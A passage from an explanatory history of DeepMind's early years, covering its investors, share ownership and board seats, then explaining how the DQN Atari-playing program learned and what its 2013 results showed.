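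Documents from the time confirm that Hassabis gave a talk on AGI at the Summit and that Luke Nosek, a Founders Fund partner who had been at PayPal with Thiel, joined DeepMind's board in February 2011. The introduction, the chess and the next-day meeting are known only from later accounts. Since Hassabis's talk was about AGI, he would have had little reason to hide that aim from Thiel the same weekend.

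In a 2017 talk quoted by Business Insider, Hassabis said that Thiel "decided to invest within the first meeting". Nosek joined the board six months after the Summit, which is consistent with Hassabis's account because DeepMind did not legally exist until late September and the legal work for an investment takes time. Metz and colleagues put the investment at £1.4 million.

### Why Nosek and Thiel said yes

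Nosek was the more enthusiastic of the two. He had been an early believer in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and had pressed Founders Fund to keep investing more in it. By Mallaby's account to Ferriss, Nosek was looking for the next Musk in 2010 and had already made a few other bets on frontier technology when Hassabis came along. He saw an articulate founder who had been the second-best chess player in the world for his age and a five-time winner of a contest in which competitors play several mind games. Hassabis had also wanted to build powerful AI since he was about 17.

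Thiel gave Mallaby a reason that had more to do with persistence. He thought that missionary entrepreneurs tend to have "one company inside them", and that for Hassabis it was the one that would build AGI. Investors like such founders because they are unlikely to give up when the work gets hard. Hassabis later told the Stanford audience that if DeepMind had not worked out, he would have found some other way to work on AI, in academia or elsewhere.

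That devotion could also have worried an investor. Hassabis wanted a company because he could not do the work at a university, and such a founder may not care much when, or even whether, shareholders get their money back. His chess skill and determination, which he had also had at Elixir, did not show that the problem could be solved.

Thiel also liked the bet because it was unpopular. *Book review*, the LessWrong discussion of Mallaby's history, says this was part of why he was comfortable investing in 2010, and that by late 2012 he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream to put in more. A preference for unpopular bets makes sense because shares in a company that others have dismissed are cheap, so an investor who is right about it makes far more than one who buys into a company everyone already expects to do well.

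Thiel had set up Founders Fund so that a partner with enough conviction could make such a bet without a vote. Most venture firms vote on each investment, so a few doubtful partners can block one. According to passages from Mallaby's book that Ferriss read out, Thiel believed that voting would fill the portfolio with middling companies that nobody objected to, while nearly all the profits in venture capital come from a few improbable successes. Several partners had doubts about DeepMind, so a vote might well have gone against it.

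Most unpopular ideas are unpopular for good reason, however, and AI's record since the 1950s gave sceptics plenty of evidence. A contrarian investor therefore needs a reason to think the crowd is wrong in a particular case. Thiel had a reason that most investors lacked, because he had spent several years around people who argued that general intelligence was possible and might come within decades. It was still unclear in 2010 whether this was a good reason. The investment later made money, but one success cannot show that the odds were good when he made it.

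Mallaby said at his book launch that the founders had "no plan B", because nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI company whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. That suggests they would have had trouble holding out for better terms.

### The argument over London

Thiel's main reservation was that the founders wanted to stay in London. According to *The Infinity Machine*, he first wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley, but Hassabis talked him out of it. Hassabis said in the 2017 talk that Thiel saw the Valley's power as almost mythical and doubted that anyone could build a big technology company elsewhere. A second *Book review*, on Substack, quotes Thiel comparing investment in British AI to investment in Cambodia.

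Hassabis also said that Thiel had never invested outside the United States, and perhaps not even outside the West Coast. That may be too strong, since Fortune lists Spotify, a Swedish company, among the investments Thiel made personally or through Founders Fund, and the firm bought into it at around the same time. Business Insider calls DeepMind one of his first investments outside Silicon Valley's orbit.

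The founders had practical reasons to stay in London. Hassabis told Ahmed (2026), in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*, that the city had excellent researchers whom American companies were overlooking, and that he expected DeepMind to face no competition for four or five years. In California, it would have had to compete with Google and other nearby companies for good engineers. According to *The Infinity Machine*, London also put some distance between the founders and investors who expected regular progress towards a product. That distance suited the founders but was unlikely to persuade Thiel.

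Hassabis gave these reasons after London had worked out well for him, so he may remember having more foresight than he did. His point about researchers was still sound, since UCL was close by. His prediction about the field was too optimistic, since Google Brain started only a year after DeepMind.

Nosek settled the matter inside Founders Fund by promising to fly to London for board meetings. This was an unusual commitment, because Thiel generally thought that sitting on boards was a poor use of a partner's time and that start-ups should succeed or fail on their own. It also divided the firm, as Nosek came home from each meeting sharing Hassabis's enthusiasm while the partners in California grew more sceptical as the sums got larger.

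## Who funded DeepMind, and how much of it did they own?

DeepMind raised about £42 million from outside investors between 2011 and 2013. Peter Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, became the largest single shareholder and owned about 27 per cent of the company when Google bought it. The three founders owned about 31 per cent between them. Jaan Tallinn, whom many accounts pair with Thiel as an original backer, invested later and ended up with about 1 per cent.

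### Three rounds

The Companies House list of filings shows when DeepMind issued new shares, but not who bought them or for how much. The fullest set of amounts comes from Startup-Book's *Two great recent startup stories* (2025), a blog post that reconstructs the company's ownership. It lists rounds of £2 million in February 2011, £15 million in the winter of 2011–12 and £25 million in 2013. The dates match the three clusters of share issues in the filings. Tallinn also describes three rounds, which he calls series A, B and C.

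The dates in this table come from Companies House and the amounts from Startup-Book. Hodson is the source for Thiel's part in series A, and Tallinn for his own part in series B and C. An empty cell does not mean that nobody else took part.

| Round | New shares issued | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 25 February 2011 | £2 million | Thiel, through Founders Fund | |
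| Series B | 28 December 2011 to 12 March 2012 | £15 million | | Tallinn's fund |
| Series C | 28 March to 14 June 2013 | £25 million | | Tallinn's fund |

DeepMind also issued shares twice outside these rounds. On 22 December 2010 it split its existing shares into smaller ones and issued more, probably to set the founders' stakes before any large investor arrived. It issued shares again on 2 December 2013, less than two months before the sale, possibly to staff or late investors.

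According to Hodson, £1.4 million of the first £2 million came from Thiel. The £1.4 million was worth about $2.25 million at the time, which fits reports that Thiel first put in about $2 million. The money probably came from his firm, Founders Fund, and not from Thiel personally, since Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, which drew its figures from one of DeepMind's annual returns, names the firm as the shareholder. Other people must have supplied the remaining £600,000, and Hassabis has called Thiel only the first "major" investor.

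Reports from the time of the sale allow a partial check on the later amounts. Business Insider's *What You Need To Know About The Stealth Startup* (2014) relayed an estimate by the news site Re/code that DeepMind had raised $50 million (about £30 million). It also cited a figure of $23 million (about £14 million) for cash on hand from DueDil, a business data company. DeepMind's latest filed accounts ran to the end of 2012, so DueDil's figure probably describes the company before series C. If DeepMind had raised £17 million by the end of 2012, it would have spent about £3 million in its first two years, which is believable for a small laboratory. The £25 million for 2013 has no such support, and Re/code's total would leave room for only about half as much.

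### The investors

Several of the backers knew one another from PayPal, including Thiel and Luke Nosek. Elon Musk's online bank had merged with PayPal in 2000, and the entrepreneur Scott Banister, another DeepMind investor, had sat on PayPal's early board.

The other large firm was Horizons Ventures of Hong Kong, which invests the money of the tycoon Li Ka-shing. At the time of the sale TechCrunch, citing Re/code, called Founders Fund and Horizons "major investors". Business Insider listed the same two firms, along with Tallinn and Musk.

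Musk held 505,051 shares, about 3 per cent of the company, through a trust. Geoffrey Hinton, the University of Toronto researcher whose group's network had won the 2012 image recognition contest, held 13,126. His holding was so small that it could as easily have been payment for advice as an investment.

The investors' names helped give DeepMind credibility. Larry Wasserman, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in 2012 that Legg had told him about the plan to combine neuroscience with machine learning. In the passage TechCrunch quoted, Wasserman said it had sounded crazy until Legg told him which "famous billionaires" had invested. The investors changed his mind even though he knew machine learning well enough to judge the idea himself. He used the plural "billionaires", so at least one besides Thiel had probably invested by then.

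### Tallinn was not there at the start

Tallinn says he did not take part in series A, although he is often called a first-round investor. His investment fund bought shares in series B and C and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Companies House records support his account, listing him as a director from 23 December 2011, five days before the first share issue of series B and ten months after Founders Fund's nominee joined the board.

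Reported sale prices for DeepMind ranged from $400 million to $650 million, so a 1 per cent stake was worth between $4 million and $6.5 million. Musk's trust held about 3 per cent.

Wrongly crediting Tallinn with paying for DeepMind's start makes the company look like a project of the AI safety movement, because he was already worried about AI risk when he invested. Thiel provided most of the series A money. He also funded the Singularity Summit, but Hodson reports that he told the 2009 Summit he worried less about a robot uprising than about the singularity taking too long to arrive.

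### How a stake shrinks

Each new funding round dilutes existing shareholders, meaning that it reduces the percentage of the company they own, but they don't necessarily lose money. Suppose someone owns 1.25 per cent of a company worth £100 million (an invented figure), a stake worth £1.25 million. The company then sells new shares for £25 million, the reported size of DeepMind's series C. With the new cash it is worth £125 million, and the new investors own a fifth of it. The earlier shareholder's stake falls to 1 per cent but is still worth £1.25 million. The shareholder loses money only if the company sells the new shares for less than they are worth, but has a smaller share of the votes either way.

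Startup-Book puts Hassabis's initial stake at 80 per cent of the company. By the sale, he held 68 per cent of the three founders' combined shares. Dilution could not have reduced his share of the founders' holdings, because it shrinks all existing stakes in the same proportion. If both figures are right, Suleyman and Legg received more shares after the start, or Hassabis gave some up.

### Who owned what when Google bought it

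Pulse counted 16,406,358 shares in total. The percentages and dollar values below are calculated from its figures, assuming every share sold for the same price.

| Shareholder | Shares | Stake | Value at $400 million | Value at $650 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $109 million | $178 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $84 million | $136 million |
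| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $21 million | $34 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $18 million | $29 million |
| Elon Musk's trust | 505,051 | 3.1% | $12 million | $20 million |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.1% | $0.3 million | $0.5 million |
| Everyone else | 6,358,011 | 38.8% | $155 million | $252 million |

The 38.8 per cent in the last row must include any shares held by Horizons, Tallinn, Banister and staff. If Horizons really was a major investor, it probably owned a large part of that.

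Thiel's fund owned more shares than any one of the three founders, but together the founders had 5,039,683, about half a million more than the fund. Pulse opens by stating that the fund owned more than all three founders, which is true only if each founder is counted separately.

The stakes in the table are probably close but may not be exact. If the share counts come from the last annual return before the sale, which was dated 23 September 2013, they leave out the shares issued in December. The founders may also have held options, which are rights to buy more shares at a fixed price. In December 2013 DeepMind also filed a notice that it had changed the rights attached to some of its shares, which can affect how the owners divide the money from a sale.

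Hodson reported in 2019 that Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100 million. Hassabis's 20.9 per cent share of a £400 million sale would have come to £84 million, and less if the price was lower. Options might explain the difference.

The sale price is the largest uncertainty, though the upper half of the reported range looks more likely. Payne relayed a figure of $400 million, while City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* gave £400 million, so a reporter may have mixed up the currency signs. But Efrati (2014), in *What's Really Behind Google's DeepMind Bet*, put the price at more than half a billion dollars the day after the news broke, and Hodson later gave $600 million.

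### What the investors made

Thiel and the other early investors earned a return of 5,000 per cent, according to Hodson. With that return, Thiel's first £1.4 million would have grown to 51 times its value, about £71 million, or $118 million at the January 2014 exchange rate. But Founders Fund's whole stake was worth $164 million at the same $600 million sale price, which suggests that the fund bought more than a quarter of its shares later, at a higher price.

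A series B purchase would fit the timing, since Thiel had decided by late 2012 not to invest more, according to *Book review*. Dividing the $164 million by the first cheque alone gives a return of more than 70 times, which is too high if the fund also paid for series B shares.

Hodson's figure also allows a rough estimate of the company's value in 2011. At a sale price of $600 million, each share sold for about £22, so a series A investor who made 5,000 per cent, or 51 times the money, had paid about 43 pence. At that price, £2 million bought about 4.6 million shares. If the founders already had the 5 million they held at the sale, and nobody else owned any, there were then about 9.6 million shares and the company was worth a little over £4 million. The founders' holdings may have changed before the sale, and 5,000 per cent is a round number, so the true value could have been a few million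 pounds higher or lower.

Investors who came in after 2011 earned much lower returns. On Startup-Book's figures, they paid about £40 million, and they cannot have bought more than the 11.4 million shares that the founders did not own, so they paid an average of at least £3.50 a share. Google paid the equivalent of £15 to £24 a share, so on average they made at most four to seven times their money. Series B investors presumably did better than average and series C investors worse, since the company had become more expensive, but the series C investors had waited less than a year.

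### Votes and board seats

Neither Founders Fund nor the founders had enough shares to control DeepMind alone. But British company law requires 75 per cent of the votes cast to change a company's constitution, so anyone with more than a quarter of the votes can block a change. If each share carried one vote, Founders Fund could block a change by itself, as could the three founders voting together.

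The directors made most of the decisions. A DeepMind spokesperson told Pulse that "the founders always held a board majority", but the dates at Companies House don't match this claim.

| Period | Directors | Founders on the board |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2010 to 23 February 2011 | Hassabis | 1 of 1 |
| 23 February to 23 December 2011 | Hassabis, Luke Nosek, David Gammon | 1 of 3 |
| 23 December 2011 to 11 June 2013 | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Nosek, Tallinn | 3 of 5 |
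| 11 June 2013 to 24 January 2014 | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Nosek, Tallinn, Bart Swanson | 3 of 6 |

After Founders Fund invested, the founders outnumbered the other directors for only about 18 months. The spokesperson could still have been right about control. A company's constitution can give some directors extra votes or let the chair break a tie, and the founders may have chosen Gammon. He joined on the same day as Nosek and gave DeepMind's office as his address, whereas Nosek gave one in San Francisco.

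Swanson, an American executive living in Britain, joined the board three days before the last series C share issue. Nosek and Tallinn had also joined within days of a share issue, so Swanson may have represented investors in the 2013 round. David Silver, an adviser since 2010, never sat on the board.

Tallinn's board seat gave him far more say than his 1 per cent of the shares did. For a year and a half he was one of five directors, with the same formal standing as Nosek, whose firm owned about 27 times as much of the company by the time of the sale. Musk, who owned roughly three times as much as Tallinn, had no seat.

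## How did DeepMind's Atari program learn to play?

The best-known research the investors' money paid for is DQN, short for deep Q-network, a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen image and the score. DQN estimates how much reward will follow each possible joystick action, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It improves each estimate by comparing it with a better-informed one from a moment later. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described the method and reported results on seven games. Most of the method's parts came from outside DeepMind, but the company's researchers made them work together in a large neural network, something many in the field had come to think was impractical.

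### A screen, a score and a joystick

The Atari 2600 is a home games console from 1977 with 128 bytes of working memory. Programmers wrote more than 500 games for it, and a modern computer can run them with an emulator, a program that imitates the console. A group based mainly at the University of Alberta turned one emulator into a shared test for learning programs. They presented it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) and released the software for free. One member, Joel Veness, had worked with Shane Legg on the intelligence test made of random programs.

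The Arcade Learning Environment presents every game in the same form. The agent sends one of 18 actions, which are the nine positions of the joystick with or without the fire button. The software returns the next screen and the change in score, and signals when the game is over. It can run a game at 6,000 frames a second, 100 times the normal speed. The games came from people with no stake in AI research, so nobody could accuse researchers of inventing tests to suit their programs.

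Bellemare and colleagues also tested some learning programs of their own, but gave most of them a ready-made description of the screen. For one program, they removed the background, divided the screen into 16 by 14 tiles and listed which of the console's 128 colours appeared in each tile. This produced 28,672 yes-or-no facts, and the program estimated the value of an action by adding up the weights of the true facts. Mnih and colleagues pointed out that this helped a lot, because many Atari games draw each type of object in its own colour, so listing the colours in each tile comes close to mapping the objects.

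DQN received only the pixels, the changes in score, the game-over signal and the number of actions available. Its designers did not give it the rules or specify what each action did or which object on the screen it controlled. It could not look ahead as a chess program does, because it had no way to work out what an action would lead to. Even a program that could try out moves in the emulator could not search every possible sequence. Bellemare and colleagues calculated that looking one second ahead, with 18 choices in each of 60 frames, would take about 10^75 steps.

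### What a Q-value measures

The Q-value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount, written γ (gamma). The total is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. The six numbers used to solve the four-square corridor were Q-values with a discount of 0.9.

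*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, the fuller account that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015, gives the discount as 0.99. The 2013 paper gives no figure. At 0.99, a reward 100 decisions away counts for 37 per cent of an immediate one. DQN makes about 15 decisions a second, so 100 decisions take less than seven seconds of play. A reward a minute away counts for about a hundredth of one per cent, so the agent has almost no reason to plan that far ahead.

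The 2015 paper includes an example from Pong, in which two players bat a ball back and forth and lose a point if they miss. When the ball was approaching DQN's paddle but still some distance away, the network assigned every action a value of about 0.7, since there was time to correct a mistake. A moment later, the value of "up" was still high, but "down" had dropped to −0.9 because moving down would now lose the ball. An agent with accurate Q-values can play perfectly without knowing any rules by always choosing the action with the highest value.

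Anyone who knows the Q-values for the next moment can work out the ones for the present. An action is worth the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of the best action that follows. This is the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ × max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, r is the reward and s′ is the situation that results. The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. E means the average over anything that depends on chance, and the star means the agent plays as well as possible from then on.

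Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis, uses this equation to correct estimates that start out arbitrary. After each action, the agent calculates the right-hand side from what just happened and moves its old estimate towards the result. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates eventually become correct if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and stores each estimate separately. Their proof covers the corridor's table of estimates but not a neural network, so DQN has no such guarantee.

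### One correction in numbers

Suppose the network estimates that firing is worth 2.5. The agent fires and receives a reward of 1. The network then evaluates the new screen, where the best action has an estimate of 2.0. With a discount of 0.99, the target for the earlier estimate is

1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.98

The estimate was 2.5, so the error is 0.48. Training aims to make the average squared error, called the loss, as small as possible:

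L(θ) = average of (y − Q(s, a; θ))², where y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

The symbol θ stands for all the network's weights and y for the target. In this example the squared error is 0.48², or about 0.23. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the estimate of 2.5, then adjusts every weight slightly to bring the estimate closer to 2.98. The new estimate might be 2.51. A larger correction would be risky, because the reward may have been luck and the target is partly a guess.

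Most of the target is a guess. Only 1 of the 2.98 is reward the agent has received, and the other 1.98 comes from the network's own estimate of the next screen's value. When a game ends, there is no next screen, so the target is just the final reward. If firing had ended the game, the target would have been 1 and the network would have lowered its estimate. Over millions of corrections, real rewards come to influence the estimates for earlier actions, as they did in the corridor.

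### Why neural networks and Q-learning had not mixed

A neural network had already learned to play a game from reward about 20 years earlier. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) described a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself. Its first moves were random, and the early games could last thousands of turns. One version was given only the number of pieces on each point of the board. After 200,000 games it played about as well as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from experts' games. When Tesauro added hand-made features, such as the strength of a blockade, the program became nearly as good as the best human players. It lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

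TD-Gammon had an easier task than DQN in one respect, because its software included the rules of backgammon. It could list every legal move, evaluate the position each one led to and choose the best move, so it needed only a value for each position. DQN could not predict where an action would lead, so it had to learn a value for each action.

Other researchers tried Tesauro's method on chess, Go and draughts, with much less success. According to Mnih and colleagues, many concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore and make the values of positions change smoothly. Theorists also showed that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, meaning its estimates could move ever further from the truth. Most researchers turned to simpler functions with better guarantees against divergence, such as the weighted sums in the Alberta experiments.

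An invented example with a single weight, w, shows how estimates can grow without limit. Suppose the program values one screen at w and the next at 2w. Neither brings any reward and the game then ends, so both should be worth 0. If w starts at 1, the target for the first screen is 0.99 × 2, or 1.98, which is above its current value. Training therefore raises w, but this raises the second screen's value twice as fast, so the target moves further away. If each correction moves the first screen's value a tenth of the way to its target, w grows by nearly 10 per cent each time and passes 100 after 50 corrections.

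Training on the second screen just as often would prevent this. Its target is 0, and closing a tenth of the gap between estimate and target cuts w by 10 per cent, slightly more than the 9.8 per cent that the first screen adds. The runaway happens only when the program practises one part of the game and neglects another. An agent that learns from each moment as it happens does this, because consecutive screens are nearly identical. Its own choices make the problem worse. If the network currently favours moving left, most of its new experience comes from the left side of the screen, and if it then switches to the right, its training material changes abruptly.

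Riedmiller (2005), in *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*, identified a related problem. Changing one entry in a table leaves the others alone, but each weight in a neural network affects estimates for many situations, so correcting the estimate for one situation can spoil what the network has learned about another. In Riedmiller's experience, this was the main reason such learning was slow and unreliable, often taking tens of thousands of attempts.

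Riedmiller's solution was to keep every experience and train the network on the whole collection each time. In one experiment, a program had to balance a pole by pushing left, pushing right or doing nothing. It learned from 200 attempts with random pushes, about two minutes of real time. In all 50 repetitions, the program learned to keep the pole up for the full five minutes of every test. But the network had only two layers of five units, and each round of training took more computation as the stored experience grew. That made the method impractical for a large network and millions of screens.

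Riedmiller had also worked with Sascha Lange on learning from camera images. They first trained a separate network to compress each image into a few numbers, then applied Riedmiller's method to those numbers. The compression ignored reward, so it could lose something small but important, such as a ball. Riedmiller later co-wrote DeepMind's 2013 paper with six others. In that work, a single network learned both which visual features to detect and which actions to take.

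### From pixels to Q-values

An Atari screen has 210 rows of 160 pixels. DQN turns it grey, shrinks it to 110 by 84 and crops it to an 84-by-84 square that covers most of the playing area. This reduces 33,600 coloured pixels to 7,056 grey ones and saves a great deal of computing. DeepMind cropped the image to a square because it used graphics-chip code from the University of Toronto network that had won the 2012 image recognition contest, and that code accepted only square images.

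One still picture does not show which way a ball is moving. DQN therefore stacks the last four frames it has processed and treats them as a single input. The network has four layers after that:

| Stage | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Stacks four grey frames | 84 × 84 × 4 numbers |
| First convolutional layer | Slides 16 filters, each 8 × 8 pixels, across the frames in steps of 4 | 16 maps of 20 × 20 |
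| Second convolutional layer | Slides 32 filters, each 4 × 4, across those maps in steps of 2 | 32 maps of 9 × 9 |
| Fully connected layer | Combines all 2,592 numbers in the maps in 256 different ways | 256 numbers |
| Output layer | Combines the 256 numbers once for each action | 4 to 18 Q-values |

A filter is a small grid of weights. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the results, so a high total means the filter's pattern is present there. A filter in the first layer might come to respond to a vertical edge, and one in the second layer to a combination of edges that makes up a spaceship. Because the same filter covers the whole screen, the network does not have to learn to recognise a spaceship separately in every position. After every layer except the last, the network replaces negative numbers with zero. Without this step,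 all the layers together could only compute weighted sums of the pixels.

These dimensions imply a total of about 680,000 weights. Only about 12,000 are in the filters, and nearly all the rest are in the fully connected layer.

DQN's network takes only the frames as input and returns the Q-values of all the actions at once. Some earlier networks took both a situation and an action and returned one Q-value, so a program had to run the network once for each action, up to 18 times, to choose a move.

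### Exploring, skipping and clipping

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never discover a better one, so DQN sometimes acts at random. At the start of training, every action is random. The share of random actions falls linearly to 10 per cent over the first million frames and then stays there. When Mnih and colleagues tested the trained program, they made 5 per cent of its actions random.

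DQN chooses an action only on every fourth frame and repeats it in between. Running the emulator takes far less computing than running the network, so the agent can play almost four times as many games in the same time. In Space Invaders, however, the lasers blink and were invisible on every fourth frame, so the researchers had the agent choose on every third frame instead. This was the only setting they changed between games.

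Differences in scoring also made it hard to use the same settings for every game. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a single hit in another game can be worth hundreds, so corrections of a suitable size for one would be far too large or too small for the other. During training, DeepMind therefore counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1. The agent then could not distinguish large gains from small ones, so it learned to score often, which does not always produce the highest score.

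### Learning from stored experience

Experience replay counters the tendency to practise one part of the game at a time. DQN stores each experience as a record of the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation, and keeps the latest million. After each action, it draws 32 records at random and trains on them. *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) had already tested this technique with neural networks as a way to speed up Q-learning.

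A random batch mixes moments from many games and from many stages of the agent's development. In the one-weight example, both screens would keep appearing in the batches, and the corrections for the second would hold down the estimate for the first. Replay also makes better use of experience. DQN draws 32 records per action from a store of a million, so it uses each record about 32 times on average before a newer one replaces it. Riedmiller's method went through the whole collection in every round, whereas a DQN update takes the same amount of computation however much experience there is.

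Replay is also why DeepMind chose Q-learning over TD-Gammon's method. Earlier, worse versions of the network had chosen most of the stored actions. TD-Gammon learned the value of its current way of playing, so training on old games would have made its estimates inaccurate. Q-learning can use old games because its target depends on the best next action, whatever the agent did next.

During replay, DQN draws every record with equal probability, so it is no more likely to practise a rare moment that decides a game than an uneventful one. It also eventually discards the decisive moment when its storage is full. Mnih and colleagues suggested that a better method would favour the records DQN could learn the most from, and later versions of DQN did this.

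The complete training loop has six steps:

1. Choose an action, either at random or by taking the highest Q-value.
2. Repeat the action until the next decision, and record the change in score as 1, 0 or −1.
3. Store the experience, discarding the oldest one if the memory is full.
4. Draw 32 stored experiences at random.
5. Calculate a target for each: the reward plus the discounted best Q-value in the next situation, or the reward alone if the game ended.
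6. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the average squared error.

DeepMind adjusted the weights with an algorithm called RMSProp, which sets a separate step size for each weight according to how large its recent corrections have been. About 50,000 rounds of adjustment took half an hour. Training lasted 10 million frames. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues equated 50 million frames with about 38 days of play, which is correct only if they counted just the frames on which the agent made a decision. By the same count, 10 million frames are nearly eight days of play, whereas a person learns the basics of one of these games within minutes.

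DeepMind used the same design and learning method for every game, so the method was general in the sense that the founders wanted. But DeepMind trained a new network for each game, and a network that had learned Pong could not play Breakout.

### Was the learning stable?

Mnih and colleagues reported that the estimates did not diverge in any of the seven games, though they had no theory to guarantee this. The average score jumped up and down during training, which made it a poor guide to progress. They therefore collected a fixed set of screens before training began and tracked the average of the highest Q-value on each, which rose smoothly.

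DQN's value estimates can rise smoothly and still be wrong, and they are usually too high. Plaat's textbook on reinforcement learning in games, *Learning to Play* (2020), describes how Hado van Hasselt and colleagues later found substantial overestimates on Atari games. These arise because the target uses the highest estimated action value. If two actions are both worth 1.0 and the network values them at 0.8 and 1.2, its average is right, but the target uses 1.2. Training then adjusts other estimates to match this inflated value. Van Hasselt's correction, double DQN, roughly doubled the average score across 49 games with the same settings. DeepMind's smooth curves are therefore good evidence that the estimates did not explode, but weaker evidence that the agent was improving steadily.

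The theoretical danger also remains. It comes from a combination that researchers call the deadly triad, in which a program uses its own estimates as targets, stores them in a function such as a neural network, and learns from behaviour other than the behaviour it is improving. DQN has all three features. Plaat finds it curious that replay helped to make DQN stable, because replay makes the program learn even more from other behaviour. DeepMind's experiments showed that the combination could work, but the explanation of when and why it works came later and was still incomplete in 2020.

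### The second network

The main addition in the 2015 *Nature* paper is a separate target network. In the training loop above, the network being corrected also supplies the targets, so each correction can also change the targets. The 2015 version of DQN copies the network at regular intervals and uses the copy to calculate the targets, keeping it fixed until the next copy replaces it.

In the one-weight example, the target for the first screen would stay at 1.98 until the next copy, and w could not rise above 1.98 before then. This would slow the runaway growth but not stop it, because the next copy would set a higher target. The delay gives corrections from other parts of the game time to take effect.

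DeepMind had the idea more than a year before *Nature* published it. In *Methods and Apparatus for Reinforcement Learning*, a patent application filed on 5 December 2013, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu (2015) describe two networks and suggest copying one to the other every 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps. They cite tests on seven Atari games, with the same network design as in the 2013 paper, so the experiments in that paper may have used a target network too. The paper's loss formula holds an earlier set of weights fixed in the target, but its step-by-step algorithm has only one network, so a program that followed the algorithm exactly would have been less stable.

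DeepMind made several other changes between the two papers:

| | 2013 paper | 2015 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 7 | 49 |
| Filters in the convolutional layers | 16, 32 | 32, 64, 64 |
| Units in the fully connected layer | 256 | 512 |
| Length of training | 10 million frames | 50 million frames |
| Source of the targets | The network in training, according to the algorithm | A copy, replaced at intervals |
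| Frames per decision | 4, but 3 in Space Invaders | 4 |
| Effect of a very large error | Counts in full | Limited, so that it cannot cause a very large correction |

The 2015 version also combines each frame with the one before it, keeping the brighter value of each pixel. Some Atari games draw some objects only on even frames and others only on odd frames, because the console could show few objects at once. Combining two frames makes all the objects visible. This is probably why Space Invaders no longer needed its own setting.

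Mnih and colleagues tested whether replay and the target network mattered by switching them on and off in every combination. They trained each combination at three learning rates, for 10 million frames each time. Removing either one lowered performance. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a blog post about the paper, calls the deterioration without replay severe. In another test, on five games, the researchers kept replay and the target network but replaced the convolutional network with a single layer that could compute only weighted sums. Performance fell again, which suggests that DQN needed a network that could find its own features in the picture as well as stable training.

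## What did the Atari results show, and whom did they persuade?

The Atari results showed that one learning method, DQN, could master several different games from the screen and the score alone. Each game still needed its own network, and DQN did badly in games that required planning far ahead. The results changed many researchers' minds about neural networks. They probably also made DeepMind more attractive to Google, though the evidence for that is indirect.

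### The seven-game test

Mnih and colleagues reported scores for seven games in their 2013 paper. In Pong and Breakout the player hits a ball with a paddle, in Enduro the player races a car, and in Q*bert the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Beam Rider, Seaquest and Space Invaders are shooting games. DQN used the same design and settings for every game, apart from one change for Space Invaders.

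Mnih and colleagues compared DQN with three earlier programs. Sarsa and Contingency learned from reward, but they used weighted sums of hand-designed features. Contingency also learned which parts of the screen the player controlled. HNeat evolved a separate network for each game, and its best version got the position and type of every object from a hand-made detector. The human score was the median result of an expert player who spent about two hours on each game.

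| Game | Random play | Better of Sarsa and Contingency | HNeat, best single game | DQN, average | Human | DQN relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 52 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 19 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 106 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 3,616 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 1,720 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
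| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,800 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 920 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows DQN's score on a scale where random play is 0 per cent and the human is 100 per cent. In Breakout, for example, DQN beat random play by 166.8 points and the human beat it by 29.8, so DQN's score is 560 per cent.

DQN beat all the earlier programs on six games. On Space Invaders, it lost only to HNeat. It beat the human on Breakout, Pong and Enduro. Mnih and colleagues called its Beam Rider score close to human, though it was only 53 per cent of the human's. It was far behind the human on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which they said was because these games need strategies that extend over a long time.

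The comparison with HNeat put DQN at a disadvantage that the table does not show. The emulator always responds the same way to the same actions, so a program can get a high score by memorising one successful sequence. HNeat relied heavily on this, whereas DQN had to cope with random actions during the test. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes later tests in which the emulator sometimes repeated the previous action. The repeats badly hurt the performance of a program that exploited the emulator's predictability, but not that of DQN.

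### Forty-nine games in *Nature*

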